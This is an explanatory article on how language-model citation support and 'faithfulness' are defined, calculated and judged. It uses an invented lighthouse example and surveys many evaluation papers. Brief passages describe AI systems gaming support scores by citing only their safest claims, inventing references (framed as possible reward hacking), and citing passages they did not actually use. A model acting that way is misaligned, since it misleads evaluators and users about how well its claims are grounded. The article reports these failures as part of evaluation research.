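# Answer-claim support as a measure of faithfulness in language-model reasoning

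## What is answer-claim support, and what does "faithfulness" mean here?

Answer-claim support measures how well the sources cited in a language model's answer support its claims. An evaluator splits the answer into claims, checks each claim against the evidence cited for it, and reports the share that pass. The name is not standard. Researchers use half a dozen names for this measure or similar ones, including "faithfulness".

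The name "faithfulness" causes most of the confusion, because researchers who study how to explain AI models were already calling an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its output. A reported faithfulness score of 0.95 could therefore mean that a system's answers match its sources or that its stated reasons are its real ones. Checking these two properties takes different experiments.

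### How a model comes to cite a passage

Without outside help, a language model answers from its parametric memory, which is what it can recall from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search before the model answers. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical version, built for a benchmark of cited answers called ALCE. For two of the benchmark's three question sets, the search covered 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. A search program picked the 100 passages that best matched the question, and the basic setup put the top three to five in the model's prompt, each with a number. The prompt also included an instruction and two worked examples to get the model to write an answer with passage numbers after each statement.

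The model generates those markers as text, just like the rest of its output. It has no record of which passage it drew on, so each marker is a claim that can be wrong.

Searching first is the most common arrangement but not the only one. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before writing, 18% write the answer first and then look for sources, 20% use evidence the user supplies in the prompt, and 4% let the model decide when to search as it writes. Research agents usually work in a loop, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Proof-of-Use*. The model writes some reasoning, calls a search tool, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it is ready to answer.

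A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before its final answer. Some prompts request citations in the trace as well. The prompt in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, requires the model to number its steps and end each with the references it used, though a step that only draws a conclusion from earlier steps needs no reference. Citations are usually in the final answer, where Schreieder and colleagues found them in 91% of studies. Answer-claim support scores only the claims in the final answer, not the trace.

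In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) set a strict standard for citations, borrowing the idea of verifiability from Wikipedia's editing rules. Every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", should have citations that fully support it, and every citation should support the statement it follows. They exempt only things such as a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. In the four commercial search engines they audited in early 2023, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

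A cited source can exist without supporting the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests models on unsolved biomedical questions, checks separately whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. Of 4,649 citations that led to a real paper or record, 37.4% supported the claim beside them, 46.7% supported it in part, and the rest pointed to the wrong source.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model how old the Carrow Point lighthouse is and why it closed. (The lighthouse is invented.) The search returns three passages:

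- Passage A: "Builders finished the Carrow Point lighthouse in 1871. The granite tower is 31 metres tall."
- Passage B: "In 1902 the harbour board replaced the lighthouse's oil lamp with an electric one."
- Passage C: "The harbour board closed the Carrow Point lighthouse in 1968. A radio beacon took over its work."

The model's answer makes five claims:

| | Claim | Cites | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
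| 1 | Builders finished the lighthouse in 1871. | A | full |
| 2 | Its tower is 31 metres tall. | A | full |
| 3 | It changed from an oil lamp to an electric one in 1902. | B | full |
| 4 | The harbour board closed it in 1968 to save money. | C | partial |
| 5 | The tower now houses a small museum. | none | none |

Passage C supports the closure and the year in claim 4, but it doesn't mention money, and the radio beacon suggests a different reason for the closure. Claim 5 may well be true, but these passages don't settle it and the answer cites no source for it. If partial support earns no credit and the uncited claim still counts toward the total, the support score is three out of five. The unsupported part of claim 4 answers half of the user's question, while the supported claims 2 and 3 give details the user didn't ask for.

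The table treats each sentence as one claim. Someone else might split claim 4 into "the board closed it in 1968" and "the reason was money", and get four supported claims out of six. In *Enhancing Answer Attribution for Faithful Text Generation with Large Language Models*, Vladika, Mülln and Matthes (2024) define a claim loosely as "a statement or a group of statements that can be attributed to a source". They ran several splitting methods on the same answers. A sentence splitter produced 938 claims, while GPT-3.5, prompted to break each sentence into independent facts, produced 3,016.

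Smaller pieces are easier to judge one at a time, but they tend to lose their context. Vladika and colleagues labelled GPT-3.5's 56 claims for one medical question by hand and found that 53 held a single fact, but only 8 made sense on their own. Claim 2 has the same problem, because "its tower" could refer to any tower once the claim is taken out of the answer.

### The "according to" test

Much of this work goes back to a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence s passes against a set of source passages P if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". Claim 1 passes because, according to Passage A, builders finished the lighthouse in 1871. Claim 4 fails because it would be wrong to say that, according to Passage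 C, the board wanted to save money.

The full definition adds a step to handle sentences like claim 2. Before applying the test, the evaluator restates the sentence so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text: "The tower of the Carrow Point lighthouse is 31 metres tall." Rashkin and colleagues call the restated sentence an explicature. If the meaning is unclear even in context, the sentence fails before anyone opens the source. Their human annotators followed the same order, deciding whether they could understand the output before they saw its source. Seeing the source earlier would have let them repair a vague sentence with information that the system never gave.

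The test allows inference. Given George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a system may state that he was 25 when the album came out. In the lighthouse example, "it closed 97 years after builders finished it" would pass if it cited A and C together, although neither passage is enough alone. It is less clear how much background knowledge the hearer may use. In one of the paper's hard cases, a source gives the running times of three films, and a sentence gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the hearer must already know that those three films make up the trilogy.

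In other ways AIS is strict. It is all or nothing, so an output that leaves out important context or changes a slight detail counts as not fully attributable. It also does not measure whether the source is true. If builders really finished the lighthouse in 1873 and Passage A has the year wrong, claim 1 still has full support.

Liu and colleagues applied the AIS test with human annotators. Gao and colleagues automated it with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Their program joins all the passages that a sentence cites into one premise, takes the sentence as the hypothesis, and uses a trained classifier to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The person or model that makes this decision is called the judge.

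### The names in use

Different groups have given this measurement different names, and some of them changed it slightly along the way:

- *Citation recall* is the term in both Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, for the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support.
- *Faithfulness* is the term in *Ragas* (2023), a method for scoring retrieval-augmented systems automatically. An answer is faithful there if a reader could infer its claims from the context given to the model.
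- *Groundedness* and *answer faithfulness* are the same thing in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), which files citation recall under that heading. It also warns that an answer can be faithful to a retrieved text that is incorrect.
- *Answer-support alignment* is what Ma and colleagues call a reward they use in training. They compute it with the Ragas faithfulness metric, applied to the evidence the model cited.
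- *Claim support rate* comes from *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which records a claim with no evidence attached as "missing binding", separately from a claim whose evidence fails to support it.
- *Grounding rate* comes from *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), where claims that contradict the evidence and claims that overstate it each have a category of their own.

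Schreieder and colleagues add the broader term *attribution*, which means linking a text to its sources, with or without citation markers. In the 134 papers they reviewed, they counted 300 distinct metrics but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

The most important difference is probably which evidence counts. Suppose the model had cited Passage A for the electric lamp in claim 3. The claim would pass if checked against everything the search returned, because Passage B supports it. But it would fail if checked against only the cited passage, where a reader following the citation would find nothing about lamps.

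### Two senses of "faithful"

All of these measures concern source faithfulness, or whether the answer asserts only what its sources support. Because this is a relation between the answer and the source passages, anyone who has both can check it without access to the model.

Process faithfulness depends on what caused the model to give its answer. The standard account, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may find the accompanying explanation convincing and mistake it for the model's real grounds.

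Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The same argument applies to support scores. Someone who reads Passage A and agrees that claim 1 follows from it learns that the citation is sound, but learns nothing about how the model produced the claim. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify, so they call for methods that measure how faithful an explanation is instead of giving a yes or no.

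*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition for reasoning traces that is easier to test. A trace is faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. Researchers can test this by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected. If the answer stays the same after many such changes, the trace is weak evidence about the model's computation. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps are correct and consistent with one another. A trace can be valid without having influenced the answer. Support is closer to validity than to faithfulness, since support and validity both compare what the model wrote with an outside standard.

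Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Support scores test the second condition but not the third.

Source faithfulness can hold without process faithfulness. For example, a model could answer the lighthouse question in two separate runs. In one, it takes the date 1871 from Passage A. In the other, it recalls the date from an article in its training data, then attaches a marker for Passage A because the passage happens to agree. The question, passages, answer and markers are identical in both runs, so any score that depends only on them is identical too. A better judge would not help, because everything it sees is the same in both runs.

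Telling them apart takes an experiment on the model. One could change 1871 to 1881 in Passage A and ask again. If the model still answers 1871, the passage did not determine its answer, at least in the second run. But Wallat and colleagues point out that a model may respond to an altered document by turning to other evidence or to its memory, so the original passage could still have played a part the first time. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that, in practice, models do cite passages for claims they answered from memory.

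A citation can also correctly identify the passage a claim came from even though that passage doesn't fully support the claim. For example, the model may have read Passage C, misunderstood it, and cited it for the claim that the board closed the lighthouse to save money. Wallat and colleagues would not call that citation faithful, because their definition requires support. If we treat the two properties separately, we can say that the model cited the passage it used but misread it.

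People who choose metrics professionally can confuse source faithfulness with process faithfulness. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry for faithfulness whose formula is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. The entry also describes the metric as measuring whether explanations "accurately reflect the true factors behind model outputs" and mentions tests that intervene on the model's input, but the formula involves no such test. An auditor who followed the entry would compute source faithfulness and could easily report it as process faithfulness.

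## How is a support score calculated?

The OECD's formula divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. To apply it, an evaluator usually extracts the claims, makes each one readable on its own, finds the text behind its citation, judges whether that text supports it, and averages the verdicts. Reasonable evaluators make different choices in these steps. Depending on those choices, the lighthouse answer can score anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90, even if everyone agrees about what the three passages support.

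### Extracting the claims

The sentence is the easiest unit to use. Liu and colleagues split answers into sentences, as did Gao and colleagues for most of their question sets. In one set, where the answers are lists, Gao and colleagues counted each item as a statement. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a shared test of answering systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) that also uses sentences. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) uses smaller units, scoring citations on subclaims extracted from each sentence.

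A sentence with two facts fails a yes-or-no test if either fact lacks support, so splitting it into smaller claims is fairer when only one fact is supported. But there is no obvious point at which to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim per state but could be split further to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

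The score depends on how finely the extractor splits the answer. Splitting claim 4 raised the lighthouse answer's score from three out of five (0.60) to four out of six (0.67). If the extractor also splits each of the first three sentences in two (for example, into "the lighthouse once had an oil lamp" and "it got an electric one in 1902"), the score rises to seven out of nine (0.78).

Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, runs each sentence through a language model in three stages: selection, disambiguation and decomposition. In the selection stage, the model uses the question and nearby sentences to decide whether the sentence contains anything checkable, then keeps, trims or drops the sentence. People find this decision hard too. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect and 0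 is chance) was 0.44 in the first practice round. It reached 0.72 after they practised and discussed their disagreements.

In the disambiguation stage, the model checks for sentences with more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If readers given the context would probably agree on one reading, the model rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences this way, depending on the model.

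Claimify leaves out sentences that remain unclear in context. This makes sense for fact-checking, its intended use, because there is little point in checking a guess at what a sentence meant. It would be a strange rule for a support score. If an evaluator scored only Claimify's output, unclear sentences would not be counted, so vague writing would not lower the system's score. Under the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues, such sentences fail.

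Extraction can also lose the details worth checking. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", one extractor might return "the flag is iconic" and "the flag has numerous stars and stripes", while another might return the two numbers. Both flag the sentence as containing a fact, but a judge who sees only the first list never tests the 50 or the 13. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore break the sentence into elements, mark which ones are verifiable, and check whether the extracted claims include those and leave out the rest.

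### Making each claim readable on its own

Claimify's last stage, decomposition, writes out the separate claims and adds any context they need, usually in brackets. The brackets show the judge which words the extractor inferred. Those words are less reliable than the answer's own.

It is hard to say in general how much context a claim needs. Suppose that John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast episode about electric vehicles, and an extractor returns "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim is clear on its own, but a fact-checker could find that he opposes regulation of AI and mark it false, although the original sentence was right. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest writing a second version with as much context as possible, looking up evidence for both, and treating the missing context as important only if the verdicts differ.

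In support scoring, the citation already determines which evidence to check, which removes some of this risk. But a page can still support a claim when both are about the wrong thing. Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026) found this in *Attribute or Abstain* when they tested systems that look up facts about African companies. One system often answered a question about a named company with facts about other companies, citing pages that did describe those other companies. The annotation guide counted these claims as failures, but the two human annotators passed many of them, which accounted for 18 of their 26 disagreements with the AI judge. To catch this error, a judge needs to see the question as well as the claim and the page.

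### Finding the text behind a citation

Evaluators differ in how much text they give the judge. Gao and colleagues supply at most three 100-word passages per statement. Liu and colleagues give their annotators whole web pages. In *Ragas*, the judge receives everything the search returned, whether or not the answer cites it.

The 2024 round of the TREC test let systems cite up to 20 passages per sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) explains that human judges could not read that much, so the organisers had them judge only the first passage cited for each sentence. This lowers the scores of sentences that combine sources. For example, "It closed 97 years after builders finished it" needs both Passage A and Passage C, so a judge who sees only A can give it partial support at best.

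Splitting sentences into claims also requires deciding which citation belongs to which claim. This is easy in "Cups can be made of glass [1] or plastic [2]", but a single citation after two statements might cover both or only the second. Liu and colleagues avoided the question by assigning every citation in a sentence to the whole sentence.

### Judging support

The classifier in ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, gives only a yes or no verdict, while the TREC judges could choose full support, partial support or no support. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, but even a perfect judge would not settle how much credit partial support should get.

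A verdict of partial support can count as zero, half a point or a full point. Thakur and colleagues give it half a point, as do Song, Park and Kim (2026) in *MAVIS*, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Gibba and colleagues report both a strict score, which counts it as zero, and a lenient score, which counts it as a full point. In the TREC data, people made 6,742 judgements from scratch, and found full support in 2,752 cases and partial support in 1,652. The support score for these judgements is 41% under the strict rule, 53% with half credit and 65% with full credit.

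GPT-4o judged the same pairs and rated them as partially supported more often than humans did. Its strict score was 46%, about 5 points above the human score, and its half-credit score was 64%, 11 points above. Giving half credit for partial support therefore roughly doubled the gap between the GPT-4o and human scores.

The treatment of silence matters even more. Suppose the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts a claim. In Ragas the claim fails. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, documentation for a port of the DeepEval testing library, describes the opposite rule:

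$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims} + \text{claims that cannot be verified}}{\text{all claims}}$$

This measures how rarely the answer contradicts its evidence. The lighthouse answer would probably score 1.00, because no passage mentions money or a museum, so none contradicts either claim.

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) used DeepEval to score the faithfulness of GPT-4o-mini's answers to 250 biomedical questions. With retrieved passages, faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902, depending on the search method. Without passages, it rose to 0.978, which Bal and Puhan explain by saying that the model had no material to contradict. Yet they define the metric as whether the context supports every claim, which is what most readers would assume from the name.

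### Turning verdicts into a score

Citation recall has the same basic form in both papers that made the term common. Liu and colleagues first remove the few statements that need no source and then calculate

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need a source}}$$

Gao and colleagues keep every sentence, because they found that nearly all of them need a citation. For a statement $s$ with a set of cited passages $C$, they define

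$$\text{recall}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C), s) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{concat}(C)$ is the text of the passages joined together, and $\phi$ is the entailment classifier, which returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The recall of an answer is the average score of its statements. A statement with no citation scores 0.

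Recall alone has an obvious weakness. A system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would do very well. Citation precision deals with this by scoring the citations. In Liu and colleagues it is

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ counts citations that give partial support, but only where the statement's citations together support it fully and none of them does so alone. They then combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean.

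Gao and colleagues get a similar result with the classifier. They call a citation $c$ irrelevant if it fails to support the statement alone and the remaining citations support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C \setminus \{c\}), s) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Suppose the sentence about the 97 years cites A, B and C. Neither A nor C is enough alone, but removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported, so both count. Removing B does not affect the support, so B does not count and the precision is two out of three. If two passages each fully supported a statement, both would count, because human writers also cite extra sources for important claims.

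Details like these can change a score substantially. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports precision and recall under both ALCE's original formulas and revised ones. For GPT-3.5 in one setup, the revision raised precision from 39.5% to 72.3% and recall from 23.7% to 26.1%.

Papers also use the word "precision" for different measures. Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use it for a share of citations, while Gibba and colleagues use it for a share of claims. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning over patient records, defines "claim-level precision" as the supported share of all claims, including those with no usable citation, which is very nearly what the other papers call recall.

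The Ragas formula is simpler, since citations play no part in it:

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

$S$ is the set of statements that a language model extracted from the answer, and $V$ is the subset that the model judged the retrieved context to support. The *Faithfulness* page in the current Ragas documentation gives the same formula.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, needed a score they could use as a reward while training a research agent. For each claim $c$ they compute a recall $r(c)$ and a precision $p(c)$. If the claim has citations, $r(c)$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and $p(c)$ is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If the claim has none, a judge decides whether it needs one. A claim that needs a citation gets $r(c) = 0$, a claim that doesn't gets $r(c) = 1$, and $p(c)$ is 1 in both cases. Then

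$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)}, \qquad \text{reward} = 0.6\,\overline{f} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $f(c)$ is 0 if both terms are 0, and $\overline{f}$ is the average over claims. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of distinct cited identifiers that lead to a real snippet, so an invented identifier lowers the reward directly.

In the lighthouse answer, the first three claims get $f = 1$. Claim 4 has $r = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, so its $f$ is 0.67. If the judge decides that the museum claim needs no source, the claim gets 1 and the average is 0.93. If the judge decides that it does need one, the claim gets 0 and the average is 0.73. All three identifiers are real, so the full reward is 0.96 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

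*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* proposes several figures side by side, as part of a protocol for human evaluators that has yet to be run. Let $N$ be the number of claims, $N_2$ the number with full support, and $N_A$ the number whose cited evidence an evaluator can open and assess. Then

$$\text{claim support rate} = \frac{N_2}{N}, \quad \text{conditional support rate} = \frac{N_2}{N_A}, \quad \text{assessment coverage} = \frac{N_A}{N}$$

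The claim support rate is the conditional support rate multiplied by coverage. For the lighthouse answer, this is 3/4 × 4/5 = 3/5. If no claim has assessable evidence, evaluators should report the conditional support rate as "not estimable" instead of zero.

### One answer, five scores

With the verdicts held fixed, these rules give the lighthouse answer five different scores.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Where a rule like this appears |
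|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, no credit for partial support | 3 / 5 | 0.60 | Citation recall in Gao and colleagues; claim support rate in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* |
| All claims, half credit | 3.5 / 5 | 0.70 | Weighted recall in Thakur and colleagues; recall in Song and colleagues |
| Cited claims only, no credit for partial support | 3 / 4 | 0.75 | Conditional support rate in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* |
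| Cited claims only, half credit | 3.5 / 4 | 0.875 | Weighted precision in Thakur and colleagues |
| All claims, half credit, uncited claim excused | 4.5 / 5 | 0.90 | The recall term in Shao and colleagues |

A paper could fairly describe almost any of these scores as the share of claims that the evidence supports. A gap of 0.30 between two systems would usually look like a large improvement, but here it comes entirely from differences in how the scores are calculated.

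Excusing the museum claim raises the score even more than leaving it out. An excused claim counts as fully supported, adding to both the numerator and the denominator, although nobody has checked it. Liu and colleagues remove exempt statements from both. They also would not exempt this one, because it is about the outside world and a visitor might well act on it.

### Claims that drop out of the denominator

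Suppose the model had left the citation marker off claim 4. The answer would be worse, because the reader would have one fewer source to check. But the score over cited claims would rise from 0.75 to 1.00, since the remaining three have full support, while the score over all claims would stay at 0.60. A system can therefore get a perfect score over cited claims by citing only its safest sentences.

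Removing the marker raises the conditional rate from 0.75 to 1.00 but lowers assessment coverage from 0.80 to 0.60, which shows that the higher rate comes from assessing fewer claims. For this reason, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* makes the rate over all claims the primary measure and requires coverage to be reported next to the conditional rate.

A cited page may be uncheckable because it is behind a paywall or blocks automated visitors. That is hardly the fault of the system that cited it, so Gibba and colleagues exclude such claims and report how many there were, at most 2% for each system. *CliniCARE-Bench* counts a claim as unsupported if the cited record can't be found or the evidence can't verify the claim. Its citations point to records in a supplied patient file, so a missing record is more likely than an inaccessible web page to be the model's error.

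Exclusion also affects some subjects more than others. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines invented references and leaves an answer out of its main analysis if every source it cited was uncheckable. Across 25,530 answers with citations, this removed 0.03% of academic answers, 0.10% of medical answers and 3.90% of legal answers. A second analysis, planned in advance, treats uncheckable sources as fabricated. Researchers could likewise calculate support scores a second time, counting uncheckable claims as failures, to see whether their conclusion still holds.

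Average precision also leaves out questions on which a system makes no claims. Gibba and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of answerable questions about a named company that received a supported answer. Two simple search systems both had a precision of 0.98, but one covered 78% of these questions and the other 63%. A more elaborate agent had a precision of 0.68 but a coverage of zero. It started no research on 45 of the 66 queries about a named company, so those queries did not count towards its precision.

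### Averaging over many answers

The same agent has a precision of 0.68 when averaged per query and 0.39 when all its claims are pooled. The pooled score is lower because the agent's failures came in long answers. When Gibba and colleagues asked about an invented firm called Benue Crestline Agro Industries, the agent returned facts about 17 other companies. That answer adds only one zero to the per-query average, but every claim in it counts in the pooled score.

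Averaging per query stops a few long answers from dominating the score. Pooling the claims gives the probability that a randomly chosen claim has support, which may be more useful to a reader of long answers. Gibba and colleagues chose the per-query figure as their main result after seeing the results, but they disclose this and report both figures.

Song and colleagues average precision within each sentence first, so a sentence with ten citations weighs no more than a sentence with one.

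### Scoring against a fixed list of sources

In another approach, the people who build a benchmark decide in advance which sources answer each question, and an evaluator compares the answer's citations with that list instead of using a judge. For example, *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about simulated company emails and supplies a reference answer and a set of citations for each question.

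For the lighthouse question, which asks only about age and closure, the list would be Passages A and C. The answer cites A, B and C, so it includes everything on the list (a recall of 1.00) plus one passage that isn't on it (a precision of 0.67), for an F1 of 0.80. The unsupported motive in claim 4 doesn't affect the score, because the method doesn't compare the claim with the passage. But the method takes little work, is repeatable, and detects when an answer fails to cite a passage that the question called for. A support score can't detect this because it is calculated from the claims the answer makes.

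Fixed lists work badly when the same fact appears in several places. Suppose a fourth passage also reported the closure and its reason, and the model cited that passage instead of C. The model's claims would be equally well supported, but its F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 200 questions from MMDocRAG, a benchmark where systems choose which of 15 candidate quotes to cite. In 28% of the usable questions, a quote missing from the official list was enough to establish a required fact. A language model did the annotation, and two human reviewers checked a sample. Applying all their corrections changed the scores by at most 0.003.

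Yuan and colleagues then rescored 91 published systems, giving credit for any quote that stated the same fact. The average F1 rose from 0.533 to 0.601. Among the 65 competitive systems, 11% of the pairs swapped order. GPT-4.1 with image input stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and GPT-4.1-mini from 10th to 21st. A version of Qwen2.5-14B that MMDocRAG's developers had fine-tuned rose from 20th to 4th.

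The two systems that fell cited about five quotes per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen models cited no more than two. In 46% of the questions, quotes on the official list repeated one another. The original rule required a system to cite every repeated quote to get full recall, but under the new rule it only had to cite the fact once. For 9 of 196 questions, the official list also omitted the only quotes that established some required fact, so a system lost points for citing the right evidence.

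## How reliable are the automatic judges of support?

The five scores for the lighthouse answer all used the same verdicts about support. In practice, a model usually gives those verdicts, and switching to another model can change the score as much as changing the formula does. Current judges handle clear cases well, but they disagree with people and with one another, mostly about partial support.

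### Classifiers, prompted models and thresholds

The two main kinds of automatic judge are entailment classifiers and prompted language models. ALCE's classifier, known as TRUE or AutoAIS, has 11 billion parameters and outputs "1" for entailment and "0" otherwise. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the claim, the evidence and instructions, and writes a verdict.

Either kind of judge, a classifier or a prompted model, can produce a probability that a claim is supported. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) counted a claim as supported if the probability was at least 0.5 that a classifier would output "1", or that a prompted model would begin its reply with "Yes". They got only a verdict from GPT-4o, so they had no threshold to adjust for it.

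Raising the threshold rejects more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. Because verdicts depend on the threshold, a judge can rank claims well and still misclassify many of them. Ranking is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Verdicts are measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that pass and the share of unsupported claims that fail. Guessing gives 50% on both measures. On claims from generative search engines, a classifier called TrueTeacher had an AUC of 80.5% but a balanced accuracy of only 57.8%, so 0.5 was a poor threshold for it. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 79.2%, and MiniCheck, a classifier less than a tenth the size of TrueTeacher, reached 76.3%.

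Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five judges score the same answers from research agents. Depending on the judge, between about 3% and 18% of the citations were unsupported. They also tested the judges on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels:

| Judge | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims rejected |
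|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| Ragas | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The first and last rows look very different mainly because the judges use different thresholds for calling a claim supported. Their AUCs were 0.88 and 0.90, so they separate supported from unsupported claims about equally well.

These error rates can distort a support score badly. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of claims have support, and a judge passes a share $a$ of those and rejects a share $b$ of the others. Then

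$$\text{measured score} = a\pi + (1-b)(1-\pi)$$

If 80% of claims have support, AttrScore-3B would label 81% of them as supported, and DeBERTa-NLI 21%. AttrScore-3B comes close only because it accepts nearly as many unsupported claims as it rejects supported ones.

The formula also shows that the SciFact error rates cannot hold for the agents' answers, at least at the same thresholds. A judge that passed only 25% of supported claims would mark at least 75% of citations as unsupported, far above 18%. The agents' sentences were probably easier to judge, perhaps because they stayed closer to the passages. A judge's error rates on one kind of text do not reliably predict its error rates on another.

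Judges with similar overall scores may flag different citations. Among the three judges that gave continuous scores, when one flagged a citation, another flagged it only 27% to 30% of the time.

### Agreement with people

Older judges already had the most trouble with partial support. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on 12,681 statement-citation pairs labelled by Liu and colleagues' annotators. AutoAIS had an AUC of 92.6% when distinguishing full support from none, 82.3% when distinguishing full from partial, and 73.9% when distinguishing partial from none. It gave one partially supported sentence a score of 0.0004. GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 57.8% when distinguishing full support from none, little better than guessing. Prompted models have improved a great deal since then.

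In the 2024 TREC test, GPT-4o and the human judges chose the same label, out of three options, for 56% of pairs. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, given how often each used each label. When Thakur and colleagues showed the human judges GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%. These judgements covered different topics, but some of the rise probably came from the judges deferring to GPT-4o's label.

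Not every disagreement was GPT-4o's mistake. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 of the disputed pairs without seeing the earlier labels. For pairs from the first group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time. The original judges had sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, and it rated sentences as partially supported when they shared only a theme with the passage.

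A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed more closely with GPT-4o than the person did. Both models labelled about half the disputed pairs as partial support. The models may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

Automatic judges do better at ranking systems than at judging single claims. A judge that gives every system too much credit can still put them in the right order. In the 2024 test, the rankings from GPT-4o and from people had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports a similar pattern for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose scores ranked whole systems much as the human assessors did but varied more on individual questions.

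Similar averages can also hide disagreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 rated the groundedness of answers from a policy assistant for students on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.63 for people and 1.67 for GPT-5.4, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.40. Sometimes people gave the higher rating and sometimes GPT-5.4 did, so the differences largely cancelled out in the averages.

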